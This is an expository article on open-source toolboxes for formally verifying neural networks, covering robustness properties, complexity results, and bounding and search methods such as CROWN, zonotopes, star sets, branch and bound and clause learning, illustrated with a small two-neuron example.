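# Open-source toolboxes for formally verifying neural networks, and the properties they can check

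## What it means to verify a neural network

Verifying a neural network means using a computer to prove mathematically that the trained network behaves as intended on every input in a given set. The methods come from the formal verification of software and hardware. Verification matters most to people who want to use networks in aircraft, cars or medical devices, where a single bad output can do serious harm. A program that attempts such a proof is a *verifier*. A *toolbox* is a software package that offers one or more verification methods, along with code to load networks and properties.

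*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test case from aviation, an analysis of 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and outputs an advisory, either "clear of conflict" or a turn. The team proved, among other things, that the output is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Each network has 300 hidden nodes, while some dedicated tools at the time could handle only 10 or 20.

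### Networks, properties and a small example

After training, a neural network is a fixed function $f$ from an input vector $x$ to an output vector $y = f(x)$. Each layer in turn multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. Much of the verification literature concerns one activation function, the rectified linear unit, defined as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$.

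A *property*, or specification, consists of a set $X$ of permitted inputs and a set $Y$ of safe outputs. The claim to prove, in the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, is

$$x \in X \Rightarrow f(x) \in Y.$$

For an image classifier, the usual property is *local robustness*. $X$ is the set of all images within a stated distance $\epsilon$ of a given image, and $Y$ is the set of all outputs in which the original label still gets the highest score. The ACAS Xu property has the same form, but its $X$ is the set of readings that put the intruder far away.

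A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, and let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, which leaves four cases:

| $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $y$ becomes | Range of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | $2x_1$ | 0 to 2 |
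| at least 0 | at most 0 | $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 to 2 |
| at most 0 | at least 0 | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 to 2 |
| at most 0 | at most 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every case, $y$ lies between 0 and 2. The inputs $(t, 0)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1 give $y = 2t$, which takes every value in that interval, so the output range is exactly $[0, 2]$.

Three candidate properties are that $y$ is always at most 3, at most 2.5, or at most 1.5. The range shows that the first two hold and the third fails, since the input $(1, 0)$ gives $y = 2$. A verifier starts without the range and has to work out as much of it as it needs to decide each property. Its estimate can be quite loose for a threshold of 3 but must be tighter for 2.5.

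### Why testing is not enough

People usually check a network by running it on many inputs and looking at the outputs. In the small network, $y$ exceeds 1.999999 only in a sliver along the edge $x_1 = 1$, which covers about one four-millionth of the square. If a tester draws a million inputs at random, there is about a 78 per cent chance that none falls in the sliver. Every test would then pass, and the tester would wrongly conclude that $y$ never exceeds 1.999999.

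A tester could check a network with two inputs on a fine grid of points, but the grid quickly becomes too large as the number of inputs grows. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and a grid with only two settings for each value already has $2^{3072}$ points. Liu and colleagues call the input space effectively infinite for this reason. Passing tests show only that a property holds for the inputs tested, so proving it for the set $X$ requires reasoning about the set as a whole.

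### The search for a counterexample

Most verifiers determine whether a *counterexample* exists, meaning an input $x$ in $X$ with $f(x)$ outside $Y$. They report the result in terms from constraint solving. *Sat* (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, and *unsat* means that none does, so the property holds. Newcomers can easily misread "sat" as meaning that the property is satisfied.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has compared tools every year since 2020, follows this convention. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each specification file describes what a counterexample would look like. For local robustness, the condition is that some other label scores at least as high as the original one.

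This reversal suits constraint solvers, which search for values that meet a set of constraints. A sat answer is also easier for an outsider to check than an unsat answer, because it comes with a concrete input on which anyone can run the network. An unsat answer is a claim about infinitely many inputs and has no such quick test. When two tools disagree at VNN-COMP, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that returned sat and run the network on the input it supplied.

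A verifier can also fail to answer. It returns *unknown* if its method finishes without settling the question, and *timeout* if it runs out of time first. On the small network, a crude method might establish only that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each at most 2, and therefore that $y$ is at most 4. This bound is correct but settles none of the three questions, so a tool that stops there has to return unknown.

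A verifier is *sound* if it never reports that a false property holds, and *complete* if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Definitions of completeness vary somewhat. Liu and colleagues also require every violation reported by a complete solver to be genuine, while *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a complete algorithm as one that recognises every true property as true. The same paper is about a more serious problem, the gap between the arithmetic of a proof and the floating-point arithmetic of the network in use.

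Unsoundness is far worse than incompleteness, because it gives the user false assurance rather than no answer. VNN-COMP therefore gives 10 points for a correct sat or unsat result, nothing for unknown or timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong result. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, is unsound. It samples inputs, pushes the most promising ones towards extreme outputs, and returns unsat if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. An untested input could still produce an output outside that range, and the tool's developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, is incomplete. It tries an attack, then two bounding methods in turn, and returns unknown if none settles the question.

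### Unstable neurons and the explosion of cases

The difficulty comes from the activation functions. A network without them computes a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and its standard verification questions are *linear programs*, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes. Solving a linear program means finding values that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Computers can do this in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

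A ReLU breaks this because it has two phases. It is *active* when its input is positive, and passes the input through, and *inactive* when its input is negative, and outputs zero. A neuron that stays in one phase over the whole of $X$ is linear there and needs no case split. A neuron is *unstable* if its input can be positive or negative over $X$. In the small network both neurons are unstable, because $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ each range from $-2$ to 2. Stability depends on the input set as well as the weights. If $X$ is reduced to $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1 and $x_2$ between $-0.5$ and 0.5, both neurons are active throughout, so $y = 2x_1$ and no split is needed.

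Choosing a phase for every unstable neuron reduces the network to an affine map and the verification question to a linear program. With $n$ unstable neurons there are up to $2^n$ such choices, which gave the four rows in the table above. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so if none were stable there would be about $2 \times 10^{90}$ choices. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose solver that treats each ReLU as an either-or may call its linear-programming routine a number of times that is exponential in the number of ReLUs.

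Many combinations of phases never occur, so the actual number of linear pieces is smaller. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound that grows as $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, where $n$ is here the number of neurons per hidden layer, $\ell - 1$ the number of hidden layers and $d$ the number of inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula gives $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$. This bound is loose and far below $10^{90}$, but $10^{51}$ pieces would still be too many to check one by one.

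### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Probably no method can avoid the cases altogether for every network. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the counterexample question for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them.

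The original proof used the counterexample as the certificate but didn't show that it could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022) fixed this in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* by using the ReLU phases as the certificate instead. Once the active ReLUs have been guessed, only a linear program remains to be solved. They also repaired the hardness half of the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

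*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows why exact verification is hard by encoding a logic puzzle as a ReLU network. The puzzle has $m$ clauses, each of the form "A or B or not C", and deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them is a classic NP-complete problem. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes four ReLUs that together add 1/3 to the output if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output, so the largest possible output is one third of the greatest number of clauses that can be satisfied together. The output therefore always stays at or below $(m-1)/3$ exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast, exact verifier for all ReLU networks could also solve all such puzzles quickly.

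The result is about sat answers, which have a short certificate. Under standard assumptions, some true properties, for which the answer is unsat, have no short proof.

Soltanalian showed that, under a standard assumption, verification can be hard even for networks whose weights are not precisely arranged. If random noise is added to every weight and bias, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network. Froese and colleagues showed that, if a common conjecture about how much computation logic puzzles require is right, enumerating a network's linear pieces is close to the best possible method in the worst case.

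These results all describe the worst case, and Soltanalian states that the theorem does not make typical trained networks hard to verify. The difficulty depends on the number of unstable neurons. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the total number of ReLU neurons, stable or not, has a fixed limit. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) attribute the exponential complexity of exact analysis to unstable activations. In the ACAS Xu experiments, many ReLUs never needed a split, which cut the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

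Competition results also show that people can verify useful networks even though the problem is NP-complete. At VNN-COMP 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 per cent, where an instance is one network with one property and one time limit. Even SuperSimple settled 1,551. These figures somewhat overstate how capable the tools are, since the participants vote on which benchmarks go into that track. And because the problem is NP-complete, there is, as far as anyone knows, no guarantee that the next network will be quick to verify.

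### The parts of a toolbox

Whatever its method, a toolbox needs roughly the same parts:

- a **network loader**, which reads the trained network from a file, usually in the ONNX format;
- a **property parser**, which reads the property, usually in the VNN-LIB language;
- a **bounding engine**, which computes limits on the values that neurons and outputs can take over a set of inputs;
- a **search procedure**, which splits the problem into cases when the limits are too loose, and keeps track of the cases still open;
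- a **counterexample checker**, which runs the network on a suspect input to confirm the violation.

Suppose the question is whether $y$ is at most 1.5. The loader supplies the weights, and the parser supplies the square of inputs and the condition for a counterexample, $y > 1.5$. The bounding engine computes an upper bound of 4 on $y$, which is too loose to rule out a counterexample. The search then splits the problem into smaller cases or tries promising points, and eventually finds an input like $(1, 0)$. The checker computes $y = 2$ for this input, and the tool returns sat.

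Toolboxes divide the work differently. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes separate parsers for networks and properties, a component that propagates bounds through the layers, and a solver that splits on ReLU phases and receives fresh bounds at every step. Marabou can also produce and check a proof of an unsat answer, which VNN-COMP does not yet require. NNV has two main modules, one that computes the sets of possible outputs and one that compares them with the property. In *ModelVerification.jl* (Wei, Marzari and colleagues, 2024), the user picks the search, splitting and bounding methods separately.

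The table below lists the main toolboxes, with details from Wu and colleagues for Marabou, Wei and colleagues for ModelVerification.jl, and chiefly Ladner and colleagues for the rest. *Branch and bound* means splitting a problem into cases and bounding each until all are settled. *Zonotopes* and *star sets* are geometric shapes that tools use to enclose the values a layer can produce. PyRAT is the only closed-source entry, though it has a free licence for academic research. Vibecheck, the runner-up at VNN-COMP 2026, is a new tool from Stony Brook University that combines most of the methods listed. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

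| Toolbox | Maker | Language | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and partners | Python | Linear bound propagation with branch and bound |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | MATLAB | Star sets |
| n2v | Vanderbilt University | Python | Star sets, zonotopes and boxes |
| ModelVerification.jl | Carnegie Mellon University | Julia | Branch and bound with interchangeable parts |
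| Marabou | Stanford, Hebrew University of Jerusalem and partners | C++, with a Python interface | Case splitting on ReLU phases with bound propagation |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | Python | Case splitting that learns from failed cases |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | MATLAB | Zonotopes with input and neuron splitting |
| PyRAT | CEA-List, France | Python | Zonotopes with branch and bound |
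| nnenum | Stony Brook University | Python | Star sets at several levels of precision |

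## How verification engines work

Toolboxes differ mainly in the shapes they use to bound a network's values and in how they organise the cases when the bounds are too loose. The small network from the previous section is enough to show these differences. Its two neurons receive

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between $-1$ and 1, and they pass on $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. The output is $y = h_1 + h_2$, with a true range of $[0, 2]$. The three questions are whether $y$ is always at most 3, at most 2.5, or at most 1.5.

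### Intervals

Interval bound propagation keeps one lower and one upper limit for each neuron and carries them forward a layer at a time. If input $j$ has midpoint $\hat{x}_j$ and half-width $\epsilon_j$, then a neuron with weights $w_j$ and bias $b$ receives a value in the interval

$$\Big(\sum_j w_j \hat{x}_j + b\Big) \pm \sum_j |w_j|\,\epsilon_j.$$

The ReLU then raises any negative limit to zero. Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ both lie in $[-2, 2]$, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie in $[0, 2]$ and $y$ lies in $[0, 4]$. This is the crude bound from the previous section, and it is not enough to answer any of the three questions.

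The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as unrelated. Neuron $h_1$ reaches 2 only at the input $(1, 1)$, and $h_2$ reaches 2 only at $(1, -1)$, so they can never both equal 2 for the same input. In a deep network, this kind of error builds up from layer to layer.

Intervals take very little compute, though, and they are good at finding stable neurons, which need no approximation. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes Luna, a bounding library that begins with an interval pass for this reason. It then applies slower methods only to the neurons that this pass has not shown to be stable.

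### Linear bounds

A better approach is to bound each neuron by linear functions, which keep track of how the neuron depends on the inputs. If an unstable neuron receives a value $z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For $z$ in $[-2, 2]$ it is $z/2 + 1$, and adding the lines for both neurons gives

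$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

This settles the first question. The bound of 3 is tighter than the interval bound because $x_2$ cancels out of the sum, but it is still too loose to settle the second question.

In a deeper network, the engine works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer, replaces each neuron by its upper or lower line according to the sign of its weight, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The interval formula then gives the largest or smallest value of the resulting linear function over a box. This method is called CROWN or DeepPoly. Each line needs limits $l$ and $u$ for its neuron, so an engine can also run backward passes from the hidden layers to get tighter limits. These passes take a lot of computation because a network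 usually has far more hidden neurons than outputs.

### Choosing the slopes

The engine can choose the slope $\alpha$ of the lower line $\alpha z$. If both neurons in the small network use the same slope, the lower bound on $y$ is $2\alpha x_1$, which is at least $-2\alpha$. A slope of 0 gives the exact answer, 0, and a slope of 1 gives $-2$.

The best slope depends on the quantity being bounded, and it can lie strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the engine has to bound $y - x_1$ from below instead. The lower lines give $2\alpha x_1 - x_1$, whose minimum over the square is $-1$ when $\alpha$ is either 0 or 1. When $\alpha = 1/2$, the expression is 0 everywhere, so the bound is 0, which is exact.

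Plain CROWN picks each slope by a rule of thumb. α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient steps, much as training improves a network's weights. Luna's version starts from CROWN's slopes, runs the backward pass, computes how the bound changes with each slope, adjusts the slopes, and moves any that fall outside $[0, 1]$ back into that range. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so the engine can stop at any point without losing soundness.

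It keeps separate slopes for the lower and upper output bounds, because the best slopes for each may differ. The slopes affect upper bounds too. For example, if the output were $h_1 - h_2$, its upper bound would need a lower bound on $h_2$.

α-CROWN is the bounding engine of α,β-CROWN and also of NeuralSAT. According to LeCates and Wu, both call the same Python library, auto_LiRPA. Luna offers the method in C++, so that tools in other languages can call it without the overhead of starting Python. LeCates and Wu report that its bounds are as tight as auto_LiRPA's or tighter on the 2025 competition benchmarks it supports, with a lower running time overall. It covers fewer operations, and can optimise slopes for ReLU but not for the smooth sigmoid function.

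### Zonotopes

CORA and PyRAT mainly use zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a weighted sum of independent variables $e_i$, each between $-1$ and 1. The input square is a zonotope with $x_1 = e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$. Applying a layer's weights and biases to a zonotope gives another zonotope, with no approximation.

An unstable ReLU does not, so the engine encloses its graph in a band with parallel edges and adds a fresh variable for the position within the band. For $z$ in $[-2, 2]$ the band runs from $z/2$ to $z/2 + 1$, which gives

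$$h_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2) + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e_3, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 - e_2) + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e_4.$$

The sum is $y = 1 + e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_4$. Each variable ranges from $-1$ to 1, so $y$ lies in $[-1, 3]$. The upper limit matches the linear bound, but the lower limit is worse than the interval's because the parallel band has a slope of 1/2 on its lower edge. However, a single forward pass bounds every layer, and the engine calculates the limits by adding up coefficients.

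CORA sends batches of zonotopes through the network on a graphics processor (GPU). PyRAT offers several variants of the zonotope. Ladner and colleagues report that when its developers added support in 2026 for properties that involve several inputs or networks, they relied on zonotopes that record relations between variables.

### Star sets

A star set allows more general constraints on the variables. Tumlin and colleagues define it by a centre $c$, generators $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and a list of linear inequalities $Pa \le q$:

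$$\Theta = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i \;:\; Pa \le q \,\Big\}.$$

A zonotope is a star set whose only constraints are $-1 \le a_i \le 1$. NNV and nnenum build their analysis on star sets, and NNV has adapted them to video, graphs and uncertain weights.

On the small network, the starting star has centre $(0, 0)$ and generators $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with the variables $a_1$ and $a_2$ both between $-1$ and 1. The first layer changes the generators to $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ but doesn't change the constraints, so the point $(z_1, z_2)$ equals $(a_1 + a_2,\; a_1 - a_2)$.

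An exact analysis then splits the star at each unstable ReLU. For the first neuron, the engine makes two copies of the star. It adds the constraint $a_1 + a_2 \ge 0$ to one and leaves it otherwise unchanged. It adds $a_1 + a_2 \le 0$ to the other and sets that copy's first coordinate to zero. The second neuron splits both copies, which leaves four stars, one for each of the four cases in the previous section. The engine solves a linear program to find the largest $y$ in each star, and the union of the four ranges is exactly $[0, 2]$.

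This answers all three questions at once. It also yields every counterexample, because the variables in each star still refer to the original inputs. For the third question, the violations of $y \le 1.5$ are the points of the square where $x_1 > 0.75$ or $x_1 + |x_2| > 1.5$. NNV can compute and plot such sets. However, each unstable neuron can double the number of stars.

An over-approximate analysis avoids the doubling by keeping a single star. It adds a new variable $h$ for each unstable neuron, with three inequalities:

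$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

These constraints describe the smallest triangle that contains the ReLU's graph. On the small network, they give the bounds $[0, 3]$, which are tighter than the zonotope's, but the engine has to solve linear programs to compute them.

| Method | Range found for $y$ | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | None |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | 0 to 3 | First |
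| Zonotope | $-1$ to 3 | First |
| Over-approximate star | 0 to 3 | First |
| Exact stars | 0 to 2 | All three |

Both tools avoid exact analysis where they can. At VNN-COMP 2026, NNV first ran the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it found none, it tried a coarse star approximation, then a tighter one, and finally the exact method, skipping steps that didn't suit the benchmark. nnenum also moves between several levels of precision. Its developers have added zonotopes and simple linear bounds alongside the stars, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

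### Branch and bound

The second question, whether $y \le 2.5$, is true, but the approximate bounds stop at 3. Branch and bound closes the gap. Suppose the engine splits on the phase of the first neuron:

- **First neuron inactive.** Then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = h_2$, which is at most 2. This case is finished.
- **First neuron active.** Then $h_1 = z_1$, and the upper line for the second neuron gives $y \le \tfrac{3}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + 1$, which can still reach 3. The engine has to split again.
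  - **Second neuron inactive.** Then $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is at most 2.
  - **Second neuron active.** Then $y = 2x_1$, which is at most 2.

All three final cases, or *leaves*, have a bound below 2.5, so the property holds. Exact enumeration would have needed four cases. The reduction can be much greater on a large network, because a bound that proves the property near the top of the tree removes the need to check any case below it.

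The order of the splits therefore matters a great deal. The 2023 version of NeuralSAT estimates how much splitting on each undecided neuron would improve the output bounds, then picks the neuron with the largest estimated improvement.

An engine can also split the input region. For the same question, it could cut the square into three strips, with $x_1$ from $-1$ to 0, from 0 to 0.5, and from 0.5 to 1. The limits on $z_1$ and $z_2$ are narrower within each strip, and new linear bounds then show that $y$ is below 2.5 in all three. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five, but an image with thousands of pixels has too many dimensions to split. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA splits both at once and repeatedly shrinks the input set around the part that could still be unsafe.

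### Using the split in the bound

A neuron split complicates linear bounds because the simple formula for the smallest value of a linear function over a box ignores the condition that the split adds. When the first neuron is active, the permitted inputs are the half of the square where $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, so $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ cannot be negative. The formula would still give $-2$ as the lower limit of $h_1$.

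Older tools handed such cases to a linear-programming solver. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to keep them within bound propagation. The engine subtracts a multiple $\beta \ge 0$ of the quantity that the split makes non-negative. Since $z_1 \ge 0$ in this case,

$$z_1 \;\ge\; z_1 - \beta z_1 \;=\; (1 - \beta)(x_1 + x_2) \;\ge\; -2\,|1 - \beta|.$$

Every $\beta \ge 0$ gives a valid bound over the full box. The bound is $-2$ at $\beta = 0$, which is useless, and 0 at $\beta = 1$, which is exact. The engine tunes $\beta$ and the slopes $\alpha$ together by gradient steps, hence the name α,β-CROWN. Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound with this method ran up to three orders of magnitude faster than versions based on linear programming.

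### Clip-and-Verify

The α,β-CROWN team's main addition in 2025 reuses linear bounds that the engine has already computed. The usual procedure takes only the maximum of the bound $y \le x_1 + 2$, which is 3, and splits because 3 is too large to prove the property. But the same bound proves $y \le 2.5$ for every input with $x_1 \le 0.5$. Only the strip with $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1 still needs checking, so the engine can clip the square to that strip.

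On the strip, $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie in $[-0.5, 2]$ and their upper line becomes $0.8z + 0.4$. Adding the two lines gives

$$y \;\le\; 1.6x_1 + 0.8 \;\le\; 2.4.$$

The property is proved without a single split.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, apply the idea to neuron splits as well. They illustrate it with the network

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 7x_2 + 6) - \mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1 - x_2 - 7),$$

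where $x_1$ lies in $[-1, 2]$ and $x_2$ in $[-2, 1]$, and ask whether $f \ge 0$. In the case where the first neuron is inactive, $x_1 - 7x_2 + 6 \le 0$. Since $x_2$ is at most 1, this forces $x_1 \le 1$, and since $x_1$ is at least $-1$, it forces $x_2 \ge 5/7$. On this smaller box the second neuron's input is at most $-19/7$. That neuron is therefore inactive too, $f = 0$, and the case is closed. Without the clip, the second neuron's input could have been as high as 5 and the engine would have needed another split. The other case contains a genuine counterexample, $(2, 1)$, where $f = -1$.

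Zhou and colleagues call this version *relaxed clipping*. It shrinks the box once, and the engine then recalculates every neuron's limits from linear functions it has already stored. On one network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full round of bound propagation.

Their second version, *complete clipping*, is tighter. It bounds a chosen neuron over exactly the part of the box that satisfies a constraint. With one constraint, this needs a single multiplier $\beta$, as in the example above. The bound is piecewise linear in $\beta$ with one peak, so the engine can find the best $\beta$ by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several constraints, it improves one multiplier at a time. In the team's comparison, Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, took 2.47 seconds per round even when limited to ten iterations,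 while complete clipping reached similar accuracy in 0.0028 seconds on a GPU.

Zhou and colleagues measured the gain from complete clipping by running β-CROWN with and without it on the same hardware. The table gives their results on four image-classification benchmarks, with the theoretical maximum number of properties a tool could verify and the average time for those it did verify.

| Benchmark | Maximum | Verified without clipping | Verified with clipping | Seconds without | Seconds with |
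|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 29 | 20 | 22 | 29.39 | 28.15 |
| cifar10-resnet | 72 | 60 | 63 | 9.17 | 6.06 |
| cifar100-2024 | 168 | 119 | 126 | 8.15 | 6.59 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 157 | 135 | 140 | 8.65 | 9.48 |

Clipping helps on every benchmark, but it verifies only a modest number of additional properties. On cifar100-2024, 42 of the 168 properties remain unresolved. Clipping has a much larger effect on the size of the search. Complete clipping cut the number of subproblems from about 7.2 million to 1.5 million on the ACAS Xu benchmark, and by 96 per cent on a set of stability questions about neural controllers.

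Reducing the number of subproblems does not always reduce the running time. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks from computer systems, complete clipping visited the fewest subproblems but took 2,846 seconds, compared with 1,166 for the best version of relaxed clipping. The extra work of complete clipping helps most on very hard problems. In one stability problem for a simulated quadrotor, the verifier had not finished after three days without clipping, but it took about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and about 22 with complete clipping.

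### Learning from failed cases

NeuralSAT organises its search like a satisfiability solver. Its algorithm, DPLL(T), combines a solver for true-or-false variables with a *theory solver*, which here handles the network's arithmetic. Each ReLU gets a variable that is true if the neuron is active, and the tool searches for values of these variables that are compatible with a counterexample. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) explains the design.

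For the second question it looks for an input with $y > 2.5$. With $v_1$ and $v_2$ as the two phase variables, the proof from the branch-and-bound example becomes:

1. With neither variable set, the theory solver finds $y \le 3$. A counterexample is still possible, so the tool guesses that $v_1$ is false.
2. The bound falls to 2, which rules out a counterexample. The tool records the clause "$v_1$", meaning that the first neuron must be active in any counterexample, and undoes its guess.
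3. The clause now forces $v_1$ to be true. The bound is 3 again, so the tool guesses that $v_2$ is false.
4. The bound falls to 2. The tool records the clause "$v_2$" and undoes the guess.
5. Both variables must now be true, so $y = 2x_1 \le 2$. This is another contradiction, and the tool has no guess left to undo. It returns unsat.

The three contradictions are the three leaves of the earlier tree, so learning saves nothing here. It pays off in larger searches, when a contradiction depends on only a few of the guesses. Duong and colleagues give an example in which the tool has guessed $v_5$ false at its third decision and $v_1$ true at its sixth. The clauses it already holds amount to four rules:

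- if $v_1$ is true, so is $v_2$;
- if $v_2$ is true, so is $v_4$;
- if $v_1$ is true and $v_5$ is false, then $v_3$ is true;
- $v_3$ and $v_4$ cannot both be true.

Together with the two guesses, these rules make $v_3$ and $v_4$ both true, which is a contradiction. By tracing the contradiction back, the tool learns that $v_1$ cannot be true while $v_5$ is false. Because the fourth and fifth decisions did not contribute to the contradiction, the tool jumps back to the third decision and sets $v_1$ to false without guessing. A plain branch-and-bound search would not have learned this, and could run into the same contradiction again under other choices for the fourth and fifth decisions.

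The theory solver uses a linear program to test whether the current phases are compatible with each other and with a violation. If they are, it computes linear bounds to check whether it can still rule out a violation. It also looks for neurons whose phase follows from the new bounds and sets their variables without guessing.

The 2023 version of NeuralSAT also restarted its search after a set limit, such as 300 cases or 50 seconds. It then tried the splits in a different order but kept the clauses it had learned. Duong and colleagues found that clause learning and restarts together let it verify 53 per cent more problems on one hard benchmark.

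Marabou also comes from the tradition of satisfiability solving, but Duong and colleagues noted in 2023 that it did not learn clauses. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) added a form of clause learning to Marabou, mainly for sequences of related queries about one network. For example, a user who wants to find the largest safe distance around an image has to check one distance after another.

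Their method keeps the failed combinations of phases and reuses them when a later question is a *refinement* of an earlier one, meaning that its input set and its set of forbidden outputs are each the same or smaller. If no input in the full square gives $y > 2.5$ with the first neuron inactive, then no input in a smaller square within it does either. A larger square may contain such an input, so the tool cannot reuse the failed combination there. Elsaleh and colleagues tested three kinds of task and measured speedups of up to 1.9 times over Marabou without reuse.

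### Mixed-integer programs and cutting planes

Another exact method hands the whole problem to a general optimisation solver. A *mixed-integer program* is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with input $z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, and output $h$, one extra variable $d$ is enough:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,d, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - d), \qquad d \in \{0, 1\}.$$

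If $d = 1$, the second and fourth inequalities force $h = z$. If $d = 0$, the first and third force $h = 0$. So $d$ is the neuron's phase, and the inequalities describe the ReLU exactly. On the small network, the solver maximises $h_1 + h_2$ over the inputs and both phase variables, and gets 2.

Such solvers usually begin by letting $d$ take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the third and fourth inequalities with $u = 2$ and $l = -2$ then gives $2h \le z + 2$, or $h \le z/2 + 1$. This is the same upper line as in the linear bounds, and the relaxed maximum of $y$ is again 3. The solver then has to split on the phase variables, as a specialised engine would.

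Tight limits on $z$ make a large difference to this process. If the only known limits on $z$ were -10 and 10, the line would be $z/2 + 5$ and the relaxed maximum would be 11. α,β-CROWN therefore computes limits with α-CROWN before it builds a mixed-integer program. Ladner and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN uses these programs only for smaller networks.

Cutting planes bring a related idea into bound propagation. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every true solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. Suppose a search has shown that no counterexample has neuron 3 inactive and neuron 8 active. The engine can write this as

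$$d_3 + (1 - d_8) \ge 1,$$

and use the inequality to tighten the bounds in other cases. α,β-CROWN has two components that work with cutting planes. GCP-CROWN adds general ones to bound propagation, and BICCOS derives them from conflicts, much as NeuralSAT derives clauses. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, BICCOS verified 25 of the oval22 properties, five more than β-CROWN, and clipping raised this to 27.

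### Gradient attacks

The answer to the third question, whether $y \le 1.5$, is no. An engine could find this by splitting, but following the slope of the output is usually quicker. In *projected gradient descent* (PGD), a common attack, the program starts at a permitted input and computes how the output changes with each input value. It then takes a small step in the direction that makes a violation more likely. If the step leaves the permitted set, the program moves back to the nearest permitted input.

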